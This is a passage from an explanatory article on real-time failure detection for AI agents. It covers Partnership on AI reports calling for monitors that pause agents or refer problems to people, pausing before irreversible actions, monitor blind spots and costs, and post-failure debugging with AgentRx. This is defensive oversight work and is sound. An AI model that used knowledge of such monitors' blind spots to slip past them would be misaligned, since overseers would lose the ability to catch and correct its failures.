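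This kind of monitoring also can't detect a team that agrees but is making no progress. In one version, the scout never found the enemy and both attackers kept waiting for its signal. All three were following the same plan, so there was no disagreement to detect. In the researchers' preliminary count, coordination breakdowns were involved in more than 30 per cent of the failures reported to them. Detecting the other failures requires a monitor that compares the team's progress with its goal.

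### Real-time failure detection for AI agents

Designers of language-model agents now face the same choices. In September 2025, the non-profit Partnership on AI published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which calls for automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen. A monitor that flags an anomaly should either stop the agent or refer the problem to a person.

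According to the report, an agent's need for monitoring depends on three factors. The first is the stakes of its actions, which are high if it handles health or financial data and low if it writes a biography. The second is whether anyone can reverse those actions. The third is what its design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or keep a memory between sessions.

Under the threshold rule, higher stakes increase B, so a lower probability of failure justifies a warning. Irreversibility determines when the lead time ends. A user can correct an agent's poor draft an hour later, but a warning may be useless after the agent has transferred money or deleted the only copy of a file.

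Unlike a car, an agent can often wait. If the software pauses the agent before an irreversible action, the lead time lasts until the person replies. Each pause delays the task, and the software has to ask the person sparingly. Suppose that five of an agent's 200 actions in a task are irreversible. Pausing only before those would interrupt the user five times instead of 200. A monitor could reduce this further by pausing before an irreversible action only when the estimated chance of failure exceeds the threshold.

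Partnership on AI wants checks before actions, during them and across successive steps, because no single check catches every failure. It acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. It stresses that designing and evaluating such monitors still needs significant research.

Designers could instead restrict what an agent is allowed to do. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar accepts that restrictions matter but argues that they assume people can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the ones they can't predict. That is a reason to use both, though monitors also have blind spots. Restrictions have the clear advantage of not needing anyone to respond in time.

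Monitors need records of what the agent is doing. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, another report from Partnership on AI, found that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce these records.

Better records also help after a failure. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a system that examines the record of a failed run to find where it went wrong. Its accuracy in locating failures was 23.6 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods that prompted a language model. Developers can use the diagnosis to prevent similar failures, but it comes too late to rescue the failed run.
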